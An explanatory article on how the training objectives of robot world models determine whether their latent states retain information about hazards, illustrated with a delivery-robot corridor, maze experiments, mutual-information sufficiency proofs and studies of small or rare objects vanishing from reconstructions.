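# How training objectives shape what world models represent about hazards and their causes

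## World models, their training objectives and hazardous transitions

A world model is a machine-learning model that predicts how an environment changes, usually given the actions of an agent such as a robot. A planner can use it to try out actions before the agent takes them, a learning algorithm can use it to improve the agent's behaviour on imagined experience, and engineers can use it to test a finished agent in simulated situations. In all of these uses, a prediction error can become a safety problem because, as *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out, it can make a dangerous action look acceptable.

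Many world models compress raw sensor data into a short code and then predict how the code changes. Compression discards information, and what it discards depends on the training objective, the quantity that training minimizes. The usual objectives contain no term for danger, so a model can score well on its objective and still discard the details needed to tell a safe action from a disastrous one.

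### From observation to rollout

Suppose a delivery robot is in a corridor that drops off at one end into an open loading dock. The corridor also contains a cart that sometimes rolls on its own.

At each time step $t$ the robot receives an observation $o_t$, here a camera image, and takes an action $a_t$, here a command to its wheels. The *encoder* $E$ is the network that turns the observation into a *latent state* $z_t = E(o_t)$, a much shorter list of numbers. In a maze experiment from *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026), the encoder reduced two camera frames of 64 by 64 pixels, plus the position and velocity of a ball, to 192 numbers. Many encoders also take in earlier observations and actions, so that the latent state can include information about things the camera no longer shows.

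Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, warns against confusing the latent state with the true state of the environment. The true state $s_t$ includes everything that determines what happens next, even if no sensor detects it, such as a loose brake on the cart. The encoder builds the latent state from sensor data alone.

The second component is the *latent dynamics* $f$, which predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action: $\hat z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t)$, where the hat marks a prediction. Feeding $\hat z_{t+1}$ back into $f$ with the next action gives $\hat z_{t+2}$, and repeating this produces a chain of predictions called a *rollout*. A rollout uses no new observations after its first step, so prediction errors accumulate as it gets longer.

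In *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), the planner encodes an image of the goal as $z_g$, rolls out many candidate action sequences over $H$ steps, and searches for the one that minimizes the squared distance $\lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2$. The agent carries out the first few actions, then replans from a new observation. A *safety filter* works alongside a planner, checking each proposed action and replacing those it classifies as hazardous, for example with braking. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses a trained classifier to define the set of failures as a region of latent space, and trains the filter on trajectories that the world model generates.

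Everything in these calculations after the encoder depends only on $z_t$ and the actions. Suppose the corridor exists in two versions, one with a closed gate in front of the drop and one with the gate open, and the encoder gives both the same latent state. Any action sequence then produces the same rollout, distance to the goal and filter output in both. Driving on is safe in only one version, so the filter output is wrong in one of them. Mootz and colleagues prove this for any filter that reads only the latent state and the action. Their one-line proof is that a function cannot return two values for one input. Training a better classifier on the same latent state therefore does not help.

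They add that the remedy depends on why the gate is missing from the representation. A different encoder could have kept a gate that was visible in the image, but no encoder can supply information about one outside the camera's view.

The encoder did drop such things in the maze experiment, which used 600 pairs of simulated scenes. The ball, its speed and the proposed push were identical within each pair, and only the position of a block differed, making the push hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The block was visible in the images, yet the encoder gave both scenes almost the same latent state. The median distance between the two states was about a hundred-thousandth of the median distance between hazardous scenes from different pairs. The filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing the push in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The experiment covered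 one environment and one training run of one world model, so it shows that an encoder can lose this information, but not how often this happens.

### Three losses in one notation

A *loss* is a number that measures error on a training example, and training adjusts the encoder and the other networks to lower it. Most methods for shaping a latent state without labels use one or more of three kinds of loss.

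**Reconstruction.** A further network, the decoder, tries to recover the observation from the latent state:

$$L_{\text{rec}} = -\ln p(o_t \mid z_t)$$

Here $p(o_t \mid z_t)$ is the probability that the decoder assigns to the actual observation, given the latent state. The loss is small when that probability is high. If the decoder outputs one image and its errors are treated as Gaussian noise with fixed variance, the loss is the squared error summed over all pixels, apart from constants.

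DreamerV3 is the best-known system of this type. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) trained it on more than 150 tasks, including Minecraft, with the same settings throughout. Besides reconstructing the image, the model predicts rewards and whether an episode continues, and two further loss terms draw the predicted and actual latent states together. Reconstruction is meant to keep the latent states informative. The networks that choose actions and estimate their value receive only the model's internal state, not the image, and they learn from imagined trajectories with a prediction horizon of 16 steps.

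**Forward prediction.** The target now lies one step ahead, and it can be either the next observation or the next latent state:

$$L_{\text{obs}} = -\ln p(o_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$$

$$L_{\text{lat}} = \lVert f(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2, \qquad z_{t+1} = E(o_{t+1})$$

Only the first formula still needs a model of pixels. The second measures the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the latent state that the encoder computes from the next image. A model that uses the second formula is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA).

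Unlike the other losses, $L_{\text{lat}}$ uses the encoder to produce both the input and the target. An encoder that maps every image to the same point makes prediction perfect but the latent state useless, which is called total *collapse*. Zhu also notes a milder danger, that the encoder keeps whatever is easy to predict and discards information a planner needs.

LeWorldModel, a JEPA with about 15 million parameters, prevents total collapse by adding a second term to $L_{\text{lat}}$. The term projects the latent states of a training batch onto 1,024 random directions and penalises any departure from a bell curve along each of them. If all the latent states were identical, the penalty would be large. However, any feature of the scene can provide the spread that the penalty requires.

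**Contrastive learning.** Here the model has to pick the true successor out of a line-up. Let $o_1, \dots, o_N$ be $N$ observations from the training batch, with the true next observation $o_{t+1}$ among them, and let $g$ be a learned score for how well an observation fits as the successor of $z_t$ under $a_t$:

$$L_{\text{con}} = -\ln \frac{\exp g(z_t, a_t, o_{t+1})}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp g(z_t, a_t, o_j)}$$

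The fraction is the true successor's share of the total score. Guessing gives a loss of $\ln N$, and a lower loss is evidence of information about the future. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which introduced this loss, proves that the mutual information between the context and the future observation (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) is at least $\ln N - L_{\text{con}}$. With 256 candidates, this lower bound cannot exceed 8 bits, however much information the latent state holds.

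*Contrastive World Models* (Li, 2026) replaces Dreamer's decoder with a loss of this kind, which scores the latent state and a sequence of actions against small patches of a later image. *The Impact of Negative Sampling on Contrastive Structured World Models* (2021) examines an older variant, which pulls the predicted latent state towards the true next one and pushes randomly drawn false states at least a fixed margin away.

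The pure reconstruction objective doesn't include actions, and none of the objectives includes a term for harm. Whether the code retains the edge of the loading dock depends on how many pixels the edge covers under reconstruction, how predictable it makes the next code under latent prediction, and whether it helps distinguish the true next image from others in the batch under a contrastive objective. Any of these criteria may happen to preserve information that matters for safety.

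### Hazards and events

Mootz and colleagues define hazards in terms of a fixed backup behaviour. Let $K$ be the set of recoverable states, those from which the backup avoids every failure and brings the system to rest somewhere it stays safe. A transition is a step from one state, through an action, to the next, and it is a *hazard* if it ends outside $K$ ($s_{t+1} \notin K$). This includes outright failures and any step after which the backup can no longer keep the system safe. In the maze, the backup was braking for ten actions, and 16.8% of the transitions under random driving were hazards.

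Under this definition, the hazard often comes well before the accident. If the delivery robot needs three metres to stop, it can no longer avoid the accident once it passes the three-metre mark at full speed, even though it is still on solid floor. Which situations count as hazards also depends on the backup, so better brakes mean fewer hazards in the same corridor.

Psychologists describe an *event* as a segment of time that an observer perceives as having a beginning and an end. *Organisation of event files* summarises a theory that people experience a boundary between events when their predictions become inaccurate enough. For a world model, an event can be defined more simply as a short stretch of a trajectory in which the way things change differs from before, such as a contact, a spill or a fall. Liu and Chen (2026) similarly treat free motion, collision and occlusion as separate regimes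 in *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*. In the models they trained, information related to contact became more prominent during collisions, and information related to the persistence of hidden objects became more prominent during occlusions.

Some hazards, unlike falls and crashes, barely change what a colour camera records. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, with the rule that the wax must not get hotter than 72°C. Exceeding that limit is a hazard, but a colour camera does not show temperature. Although part of the wax has often visibly melted by then, this turned out to be too weak a sign. The safety filter that relied on colour images failed to lift the pan in time in 85% of trials, while the filter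 that also had an infrared camera always lifted it in time.

In the reverse case, a faulty lamp flickers in the corridor but endangers nobody. *From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a definition used for event cameras, in which an event occurs at a pixel when the logarithm of its brightness changes by more than a threshold between two frames. By this definition, the lamp sets off events across much of the image. For training, the paper uses a less strict rule that compares each pixel with a learned record of its usual values. A lamp that has flickered all day should become part of that record, but one that has just begun to flicker still counts as an event.

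The robot that passes its braking point is the same kind of case as the pan. Its camera shows the same smooth approach before and after the three-metre mark, and by the time the robot visibly falls, no action can help.

### The drop, the cart and the question of cause

The cart brings in a further notion. An *exogenous variable* is a part of the environment that changes independently of the agent's actions. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, make this exact. Split the true state into $x$, here the position and speed of the cart, and $e$, everything else, including the robot. Write $x'$ and $e'$ for their values one step later and $a$ for the action. Then $x$ is exogenous if

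$$P(e', x' \mid e, x, a) = P(x' \mid x)\, P(e' \mid x, e, a)$$

The first factor on the right contains neither the robot nor its action, so the cart's next position depends only on the cart. The second factor contains $x$, so the cart can still affect the robot. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) gives a similar example of a warehouse, where customer demand depletes the stock and a manager's orders replenish it without affecting demand. In the corridor, the condition holds only until the robot touches the cart, because pushing the cart affects where it goes.

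Three accidents can now happen in the corridor.

- **The drop.** The robot drives towards the loading dock too fast and goes over the edge. Nothing else in the corridor moves.
- **The standing hit.** The robot stands still. The cart starts to roll and runs into it.
- **The crossing.** The cart is already rolling, and the robot drives into its path.

A hazard is *agent-caused* if it would have been absent, or less likely, had the agent taken a stated default action, and *environment-caused* if it would have been about as likely under that default. If the default is standing still, the drop is agent-caused and the standing hit is environment-caused. The crossing is also agent-caused, because the cart would have rolled past a robot that waited. But it can be hard to tell from the standing hit, because an exogenous variable takes part in both in the same way and the two can look the same to a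 camera at the moment of contact.

The case where the cart hits the robot as it stands still is also hard to fit to the definition of a hazard. Mootz and colleagues assume that the same state and action always lead to the same next state, and they prove that under this assumption the backup never leads out of the recoverable set. If the robot's backup is to stand still, the cart could then hit it only if the robot's state was already unrecoverable. But the cart begins to roll by chance, so the accident can happen even from a safe start. With the cart in the corridor, "recoverable" therefore has to mean recoverable with high enough probability.

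The three training losses may not produce latent states that separate safe transitions from hazardous ones. The maze is one reason for doubt, and Hu (2026) gives another in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*. Hu compared transitions that the agent can undo, such as a cup sliding, with transitions that it cannot, such as a cup tipping over. Hu ranked transitions by how far the latent state moved and measured how well the ranking picked out the irreversible ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LeWorldModel scored between 0.39 and 0.59 across four simulated environments. A model trained with a different loss, which uses a distance that depends on direction, scored between 0.95 and 1.00. The low scores apply to distances between latent states, which this type of planner uses, and a classifier might still find the difference in the latent states themselves.

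Another question is whether a model trained only to reconstruct, predict or recognise observations has a latent state that separates hazards by their cause. This matters because a filter that refuses an action can prevent the drop and the crossing, but not the standing hit. The robot has to detect the cart and move out of the way to avoid that one.

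## When safe and hazardous situations get the same code

*Aliasing* means giving two different situations the same latent state. The corridors with the open and the closed gate were an example, and the maze encoder came very close to aliasing the paired scenes. Any code shorter than its input merges some situations, and this can be harmless. A robot loses nothing if two corridors that differ only in ceiling colour share a code. Aliasing becomes a problem when the same action is safe in one of the merged situations and hazardous in the other.

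### Where the difference disappears

The sensors $g$ map a state $s$ to an observation $o = g(s)$, which the encoder $E$ maps to a code $z = E(g(s))$. If $g(s) = g(s')$, then $E(g(s)) = E(g(s'))$ for every encoder $E$, as Mootz and colleagues point out. An engineer who suspects aliasing can therefore start by comparing the two observations to see whether the robot needs another sensor or only a different encoder.

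"Observation" has to include the past here. Wang and colleagues list failure to use the history as a cause of aliasing, along with poor sensors and compression. For example, it takes at least two images of the cart to show whether it is rolling. Zhu adds that history can help even when the robot senses its whole physical state, because past transitions show how an unfamiliar environment behaves. If the wheels slipped a minute ago, for instance, the floor is probably still wet.

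No classifier on the latent state can recover a lost difference, and watching the latent state for longer does not always help either. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct a system with a coordinate $p$ that the encoder keeps and a coordinate $q$ that it drops. The control input $u$ moves $p$, while $q$ grows by itself. Safety depends on both:

$$\dot p = u, \qquad \dot q = kq \ \ (k>0), \qquad h = 1 - p - \ell q$$

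The dots mark rates of change, and the system is unsafe when $h$ is negative. In this example, $k = \ell = 1$, $p$ starts at 0 and there is no control. If $q$ starts at exactly 0, $h$ stays at 1 forever. If $q$ starts at 0.01, it grows a hundredfold in 4.6 time units, and the system becomes unsafe. The latent state is 0 throughout both cases, and the latent dynamics predict it without error, so a monitor that checks for prediction errors raises no alarm. A slow leak of brake fluid could behave like this in a robot that cruises at constant speed, if its latent code held only position and speed.

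The same paper identifies cases where lost information does limited damage. If $q$ shrinks by itself, a fixed safety margin can cover it. If $q$ also affects $p$, so that $\dot p = u + cq$, it can be estimated from the motion of $p$, although a small $c$ makes the estimate very sensitive to measurement errors. If the effect of $q$ on safety levels off, for instance at $\ell$, the rule $p \le 1 - \ell$ is safe for any value of $q$ but often more cautious than necessary. The paper calls the largest drop in safety among states with the same code the *fiber defect*, and proves a lower bound on true safety that subtracts both this defect and a margin for model error. In tests on encoders for balancing a pole on a cart, the defect, unlike the model error, indicated which encoders gave a useful bound.

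### What a merged code costs

Suppose a log contains 100 transitions with the same code and the same action, of which 90 are safe and 10 are hazards. A filter that uses only the code and the action gets the same input for all of them. It can accept them all and let 10 hazards through, or refuse them all and block 90 safe actions. Refusing half of them at random blocks about 45 safe actions and still lets about 5 hazards through.

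A classifier can do no better than give each of the 100 transitions a hazard probability of 10%. That figure is perfectly calibrated, and a classifier that labels everything safe is right 90% of the time, so neither calibration nor accuracy reveals that the classifier can't tell the hazardous transitions from the safe ones. Refusing the transitions is better than accepting them if an accepted hazard is more than nine times as bad as a needless refusal.

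Mootz and colleagues extend this count to a whole dataset. They define *overlap* as the share of safe transitions that are in a group with at least one hazard. They prove that a filter that makes one decision per group must refuse at least this share of safe transitions to reject every logged hazard. If the log above contained another 100 safe transitions in groups without hazards, the overlap would be 90 out of 190, or 47%.

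Latent states are continuous, so two logged transitions almost never have exactly the same one. The overlap is therefore measured by grouping similar latent states, and it depends on how coarse the groups are. For the maze encoder, it was 96–97% with 100 groups and 84–86% with 200. A trained classifier may be able to refuse fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests, because it can also separate transitions within a group unless their codes are identical or too close for it to tell apart.

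### Sufficient for which decision?

A latent state is *sufficient* if it keeps all the information that a specified decision depends on. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) gives two precise definitions of sufficiency for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect as much reward as possible. Let $\pi_r^*$ be the optimal policy (the best way of choosing actions) for the reward function $r$. Let $Q_r^*(s,a)$ be the optimal action value, which is the total future reward expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Let $\phi(s)$ be the code for state $s$, or the distribution over codes if the encoder is random.

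- The code is **sufficient for the optimal policy** if $\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2)$ implies $\pi_r^*(\cdot \mid s_1) = \pi_r^*(\cdot \mid s_2)$.
- The code is **sufficient for optimal action values** if $\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2)$ implies $Q_r^*(s_1,a) = Q_r^*(s_2,a)$ for every action $a$.

A code that is sufficient for action values is also sufficient for the policy, because the optimal action is the one with the highest value. But not every code that is sufficient for the policy is sufficient for action values. Rakelly and colleagues use the stricter condition, sufficiency for action values, because it guarantees that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, finds the optimal policy. Without it, Q-learning may not learn that policy even if the code can express it.

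A safety filter needs the stricter version because it has to evaluate whatever actions a faulty planner proposes. Suppose the robot's next parcel is behind it, so turning round is best whether the gate is open or closed. A code that merges the two corridors is then sufficient for the optimal policy. But the planner might propose driving on, which has very different values in the two corridors.

Keeping a value for each action in the code also matters. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) proves that a code representing an agent's goals can be enough to predict values perfectly but not enough to predict the right action, where the values are single scores rather than scores for each action. Something similar can happen with hazards. A cart coming from the left may be exactly as dangerous as one coming from the right, so a code that stored only the degree of danger would merge them,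 and the robot could not use it to choose which way to dodge.

Whether a code captures hazards also depends on the choice of reward. Wang and colleagues warn that a feature can be irrelevant to reward and still matter for safety. If the reward counts only parcels, a code can be sufficient for it without representing a bystander's foot. The definitions cover hazards if the reward is −1 for a failure that ends the episode and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the value of an action is then the negative of the probability that failure follows it.

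### Three objectives and one proof of sufficiency

Rakelly and colleagues study three training objectives that reward mutual information. Each is a difference between two entropies $H$, which measure uncertainty in bits before and after something else becomes known. Capital letters stand for random quantities:

$$J_{\text{fwd}} = H(Z_{t+1}) - H(Z_{t+1} \mid Z_t, A_t)$$

$$J_{\text{state}} = H(Z_{t+k}) - H(Z_{t+k} \mid Z_t)$$

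$$J_{\text{inv}} = H(A_t \mid Z_t) - H(A_t \mid Z_t, Z_{t+k})$$

*Forward information*, $J_{\text{fwd}}$, is high when the next code varies a lot and the current code and action predict it well. The contrastive loss $L_{\text{con}}$ is a practical way to raise it. *State-only transition information*, $J_{\text{state}}$, is the same measure without the action. *Inverse information*, $J_{\text{inv}}$, measures how much a later code reveals about the action that led to it. Engineers raise it with an *inverse dynamics loss*, which trains a network to recover the action from the codes before and after it.

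An objective counts as sufficient only if every code that maximizes it is sufficient. Forward information passes this test for every reward that depends on the state alone. The core of the proof is a chain of inequalities. It starts from $J_{\text{fwd}}$, written as the mutual information $I$ between the next code and the current code and action:

$$I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t) \le I(S_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t) \le I(S_{t+1}; S_t, A_t)$$

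Both inequalities hold because computing a code from a state cannot create information. An encoder that keeps everything reaches the right-hand side, so the right-hand side is the maximum, and any other code that reaches it must make both inequalities equalities. The second equality means that, given the code and the action, the full state adds no information about the next state. Two states with the same code therefore lead to the same distribution of next states under every action. Their action values are also equal, because all later rewards depend on the states that follow.

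The corridors with open and closed gates cannot share a code under this condition, because driving on leads to different places. Rakelly and colleagues note that the result also covers values under suboptimal behaviour. This makes it relevant to hazards, which depend on a fixed backup such as braking rather than the best possible rescue.

The guarantee fails if the reward depends directly on the action. Suppose a traffic light on an empty road changes colour at random every second, and crossing on red breaks a rule but has no further effect. The colour does not help predict the next state, so a code that maximizes forward information can drop it. One remedy is to record the violation in the state. Mootz and colleagues do this for collisions. If the ball touches something during an action, they count the state it reaches as a failure.

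### A junction and a traffic light

Neither of the other two objectives is sufficient, and a counterexample to each proves this. Rakelly (2022) restates both counterexamples as driving problems in a blog post with the same title as the paper.

The counterexample for state-only information has four places: home, a western junction, an eastern junction and a city, which gives the reward. From home or the city, a turn leads to one of the two junctions. At the western junction, a right turn leads to the city and a left turn leads home. At the eastern junction, a left turn leads to the city and a right turn leads home.

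Now let the car choose left or right at random. It spends a quarter of its time in each place, and from either junction it reaches home half the time and the city half the time. Without the action, the junctions have identical futures. The objectives have these values when the code separates or merges them:

| Objective | Junctions separate | Junctions merged |
|---|---|---|
| $J_{\text{state}}$ | 2 − 1 = 1 bit | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit |
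| $J_{\text{fwd}}$ | 2 − 0 = 2 bits | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit |

Merging the junctions lowers the entropy of the next code by half a bit. It also makes the next code easier to predict from home or the city, which lowers the remaining uncertainty by the same amount. The two changes cancel, so $J_{\text{state}}$ stays at its maximum. But a car with the merged code cannot tell which turn leads to the city. Rakelly and colleagues computed the best policy on that code and found a return of 0.5, against 1.0 with the full state. Merging lowers $J_{\text{fwd}}$ by a whole bit, so the merged code does not maximize it.

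In the loading dock version of this example, the drop takes the place of home and solid floor takes the place of the city. The junctions become two positions in the corridor, one with the edge on the left and one with the edge on the right. Steering left is fatal at the first position and safe at the second. In a log of random steering, both positions lead to falls equally often.

For inverse information, the car approaches a traffic light that is red or green with equal probability, and it can stop or go. It is rewarded for stopping at red and going at green. If the code merges "approaching red" with "approaching green" but keeps the outcomes distinct, one can still infer the action from the merged code and the outcome, because the car is past the light only if it went. With random actions, $J_{\text{inv}}$ is therefore 1 bit, the maximum for two actions. But the car has to guess whether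 the light is red or green, so the return is again 0.5 instead of 1.0.

Requiring the code to predict the immediate reward as well, by adding $I(R_t; Z_t)$ to the objective, still does not make the encoder keep the light's colour, because the rewards differ only after the decision. While the car is approaching the light, the reward is the same for red and green, so the merged code predicts it perfectly. The outcomes already have separate codes, which are enough to predict their rewards.

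The problem with this formula is worse when drivers are careful. Suppose the drivers in a log obey the light 95% of the time. If the code includes the colour, it predicts most actions in advance, so the outcome adds only about 0.29 bits of information about the action. If the code drops the colour, the outcome adds a full bit, so $J_{\text{inv}}$ is higher. The usual inverse dynamics loss is the same with or without the colour, because it covers only the second term of the formula, which is zero in both cases.

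### The falling fruit

To test whether such failures occur in trained networks, Rakelly and colleagues used *catcher*, a video game in which a paddle moves left or right to catch a falling fruit. The agent does not control where the fruit falls, much as a car does not control a traffic light. The researchers collected 50,000 transitions with random actions and trained encoders to turn images of 64 by 64 pixels into 256 numbers. They then froze each encoder and trained an agent on its codes with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using five random seeds per experiment. They also used a separate network to predict the objects' positions from the codes.

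In a second version, *catcher-grip*, the paddle has a gripper that must be open to catch the fruit. A single action sets the gripper, so its next state can't be predicted from its current state without knowing the action. The team also repeated the test for both versions with ten randomly placed coloured circles in the background.

| What the network had to read | Objective | Error, plain background | Error, with circles |
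|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit position | $J_{\text{fwd}}$ | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Fruit position | $J_{\text{inv}}$ | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Gripper state | $J_{\text{fwd}}$ | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Gripper state | $J_{\text{state}}$ | 0.46 | 0.50 |

The agents did worse wherever the theory predicted they would. With inverse information, they learned *catcher* more slowly and ended with lower returns. With state-only information, reading the gripper's state was about as inaccurate as guessing, so the best an agent could do was move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random. Even with forward information, the error for the gripper was 0.30, which is far from accurate.

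The failure of inverse information depended on a penalty the team added to remove whatever the action prediction did not need. Without that penalty, an inverse model can keep the whole image and still recover the action. The experiment therefore shows that the objective allows an encoder to discard the fruit, but not that every encoder with an inverse dynamics loss will do so. Rakelly and colleagues likewise conclude only that insufficient objectives can harm an agent.

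In a check that is especially relevant to rare hazards, they trained networks to predict the optimal action values directly from each code. The average error was about the same for sufficient and insufficient codes, but the policies based on the insufficient codes were still worse. They suspect that small errors in a few states changed the agent's behaviour. An average over mostly ordinary driving could hide a missing gate in the same way.

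### From the theorem to logged hazards

The proofs assume that the encoder's input is a complete state, that training finds the exact maximum, and that the data include every state and action. Rakelly and colleagues regard this as the best case, so an objective that is insufficient here will remain so under realistic conditions. However, the proof that forward information is sufficient in this case does not guarantee that it will be sufficient under realistic conditions.

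A camera image shows only part of the state, so a code could forecast every colour image of the pan of wax and still lack its temperature. In *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) lists as a general proposition that a code can be sufficient for prediction and insufficient for control. This is consistent with the theorem because forward information in the theorem concerns the complete next state, while Kim's proposition concerns future observations. Kim's ideal is a *belief state*, the probability of each possible true state given everything the agent has sensed and done. With a correct model of the environment, a belief state is sufficient for both prediction and control.

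Assuming that training reaches an exact maximum also obscures how little a rare feature may add to the objective. Suppose the gate keeps its position and nothing else in the scene reveals it. If the gate is open in half of all scenes, a code that includes its position gains 1 bit of forward information per transition. If it is open in one scene in 10,000, the gain is about 0.0015 bits. A perfect optimizer would still include the gate's position, but a training run that stops 0.01 bits short of the maximum may not.

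Encoders trained with practical losses can discard even features that carry a lot of forward information. The block in the maze was in one of seven cells and stayed there for the whole episode, so its position could contribute up to 2.8 bits, but the maze encoder still lost it. Mootz and colleagues had trained the encoder to predict its own next latent state and to recover actions, not to maximize forward information, and the theorem gives no guarantee for that combination of objectives.

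Coverage is the hardest assumption to satisfy for hazards. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) describes how people who steer a robot by remote control may stop recording when a collision is imminent, or step in to prevent it, which leaves only safe trajectories in the log. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from compression, because the consequences were never in the data for the encoder to discard. They also warn that thousands of images of a place cannot replace data on what a particular action does there. For example, a log may show the loading dock from every angle but contain no transitions over its edge.

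Even when hazards appear in the data, they can be extremely rare. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) report that common cases in driving perception often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while standard methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios of less than a thousand to one. They also prove a lower bound on the variance of the estimated gradient, which training uses to update the network. If only a fraction $\rho$ of the examples contributes to the gradient on average, and a further independence condition holds, the variance is at least $1/\rho$ times what it would be if only the relevant examples' contributions were kept. The factor $1/\rho$ is a million when one case in a million is relevant, but only about six for the hazards in the maze data.

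Ordinary transitions also contribute to a world model's loss, so the theorem applies only to the part of the gradient that could teach the encoder about a feature that matters just in hazards. Liu and Feng also point out that as a vehicle becomes safer, it records fewer critical events, and the remaining ones become harder to learn from.

Near misses are much easier to collect than crashes. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports that they occur about a thousand times as often in simulated testing, and that training on both improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% at a test track. That result concerns the driving algorithm, not the latent state of a world model. For an encoder, near misses would mostly provide the safe half of the comparison, since the car avoided a crash. The other half still has to come from real or simulated crashes.

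## Reconstruction and small or rare hazards

The maze encoder had no decoder, and it failed to represent a block that was visible in the image. Adding a decoder would fix this only if drawing the block in the wrong place raised the loss enough to affect training. No decoder can place the block correctly if the code omits its position, but under a pixel loss, the penalty for misplacing it depends on the block's area, its contrast and how often it appears.

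### What a small object contributes to the loss

Suppose a hazard covers 4 by 4 pixels of a 64-by-64 image and is visible in 2% of frames. When visible, it occupies 16 of 4,096 pixels, or 0.39% of the image. If the error is the same at every pixel, the hazard accounts for about 0.008% of the squared error over all frames.

In practice the error varies with contrast. If the code omits an object that sometimes appears at a fixed place, the best the decoder can do is paint the average of the scene with and without it. Adding the object to the code then lowers the expected squared error by

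$$\Delta L = f(1-f)\,n\,c^2$$

where $f$ is the fraction of frames that contain the object, $n$ is its number of pixels and $c$ is its difference in brightness from the background, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a contrast of 0.1, the hazard is worth 0.003. Now let the faulty lamp in the corridor change the brightness of half the image by 0.05 in half of all frames. Encoding the lamp is worth 1.28, about 400 times as much, although it endangers nobody.

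The formula does not include the severity of an accident. If a bright stripe along the edge of the loading dock raised the contrast from 0.1 to 0.5, the edge would have 25 times as much effect on the loss, but a deeper drop would not change that effect.

An encoder with unlimited capacity could keep both the lamp and the hazard. A linear encoder limited to $k$ numbers minimizes squared error by keeping the $k$ directions in which the images vary most. Deep networks follow this ranking less strictly but learn in a similar order. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) split images into a high-variance part, which explains most of the pixel differences, and a low-variance remainder. At every split, classifiers trained on the low-variance part were more accurate than those trained on the high-variance part. Because variance in natural images falls off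 exponentially, reconstruction training learns the low-variance part last.

The result depends on the images. *Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace* (2026) reports the reverse for handwriting, where the useful information is in the high-variance part of the pixel data. Reconstruction therefore suits high-contrast hazards better than hazards that are hard to see, such as a glass door.

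DreamerV3 also has a loss term that penalizes the encoder when its latent state differs from the one the dynamics predicted, as Hafner and colleagues describe. The term has a weight of only 0.1 and applies only when the difference exceeds a threshold. Still, an object that appears without warning can incur this penalty, so encoding it lowers the total loss only if it improves reconstruction by more than the penalty.

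### Objects that vanish

*Dreaming* (2020) reports that Dreamer's decoder left out small or thin objects, or drew them in the wrong place, a failure it calls *object vanishing*. *IntPhys 2* (2025) reports a similar failure in Cosmos, a large video model. A small ball disappeared from its reconstructions after a few frames, though the ball was still in view. The paper suggests that the ball's size may be the cause but calls this speculative.

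Ferraro, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2024), in *Representing Positional Information in Generative World Models for Object Manipulation*, trained Dreamer to move a simulated arm to a target and varied the target's size in the image. When the target was less than 5 pixels across, the model predicted its position poorly and the agent struggled to reach it. A one-pixel target worked as badly as one given only as coordinates, because the loss gives three coordinates no more weight than the three colour values of a single pixel. The image loss could outweigh an added temperature reading in the same way. Giving the target a very high weight in the loss solved the problem, but the best weight varied with the environment.

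The network that estimates future reward predicted low returns when the target was tiny, so its output was some warning. But that target mattered in every episode, and a hazard in only 2% of frames would barely lower the average return.

In *R2-Dreamer*, Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) shrank important objects in five control tasks, for instance reducing a pole to a twentieth of its width and a target to a third of its size. They replaced DreamerV3's reconstruction loss with one that makes the latent state match the encoder's image features and discourages those features from duplicating each other. Over five random seeds, their agent did substantially better than DreamerV3 on the shrunken tasks and about equally well on 20 standard ones. The DreamerV3 scores came from a separate code base, so implementation differences could explain part of the gap.

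In both studies the small object determined the reward, and world models of this type usually learn to predict rewards too. Reward prediction therefore also trained the encoder to represent the object. A hazard that has never reduced the agent's reward provides no such training signal and would probably be represented less well.

### Adding a loss over time

A small ball may cover few pixels but strongly affect what happens next. In *Small features matter*, Ikram, Christ and colleagues (2025) therefore keep DreamerV3's architecture and add an *auxiliary loss*, an extra training loss meant to make the encoder preserve chosen information. Their auxiliary loss is a prediction loss over time, computed on embeddings (the network's internal features) instead of pixels. They report significant improvements in both the world model and the agent on a set of Atari games and on the Distracting Control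 Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks with distracting backgrounds.

*Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) replaces reconstruction with prediction of the next embedding. To inspect the result, the paper trains a decoder on the frozen latent states. Important objects appeared consistently over time in the decoded images, whereas in Dreamer's they appeared briefly and then disappeared. This consistency matters for a safety filter, which needs the latent state to represent the hazard at every step.

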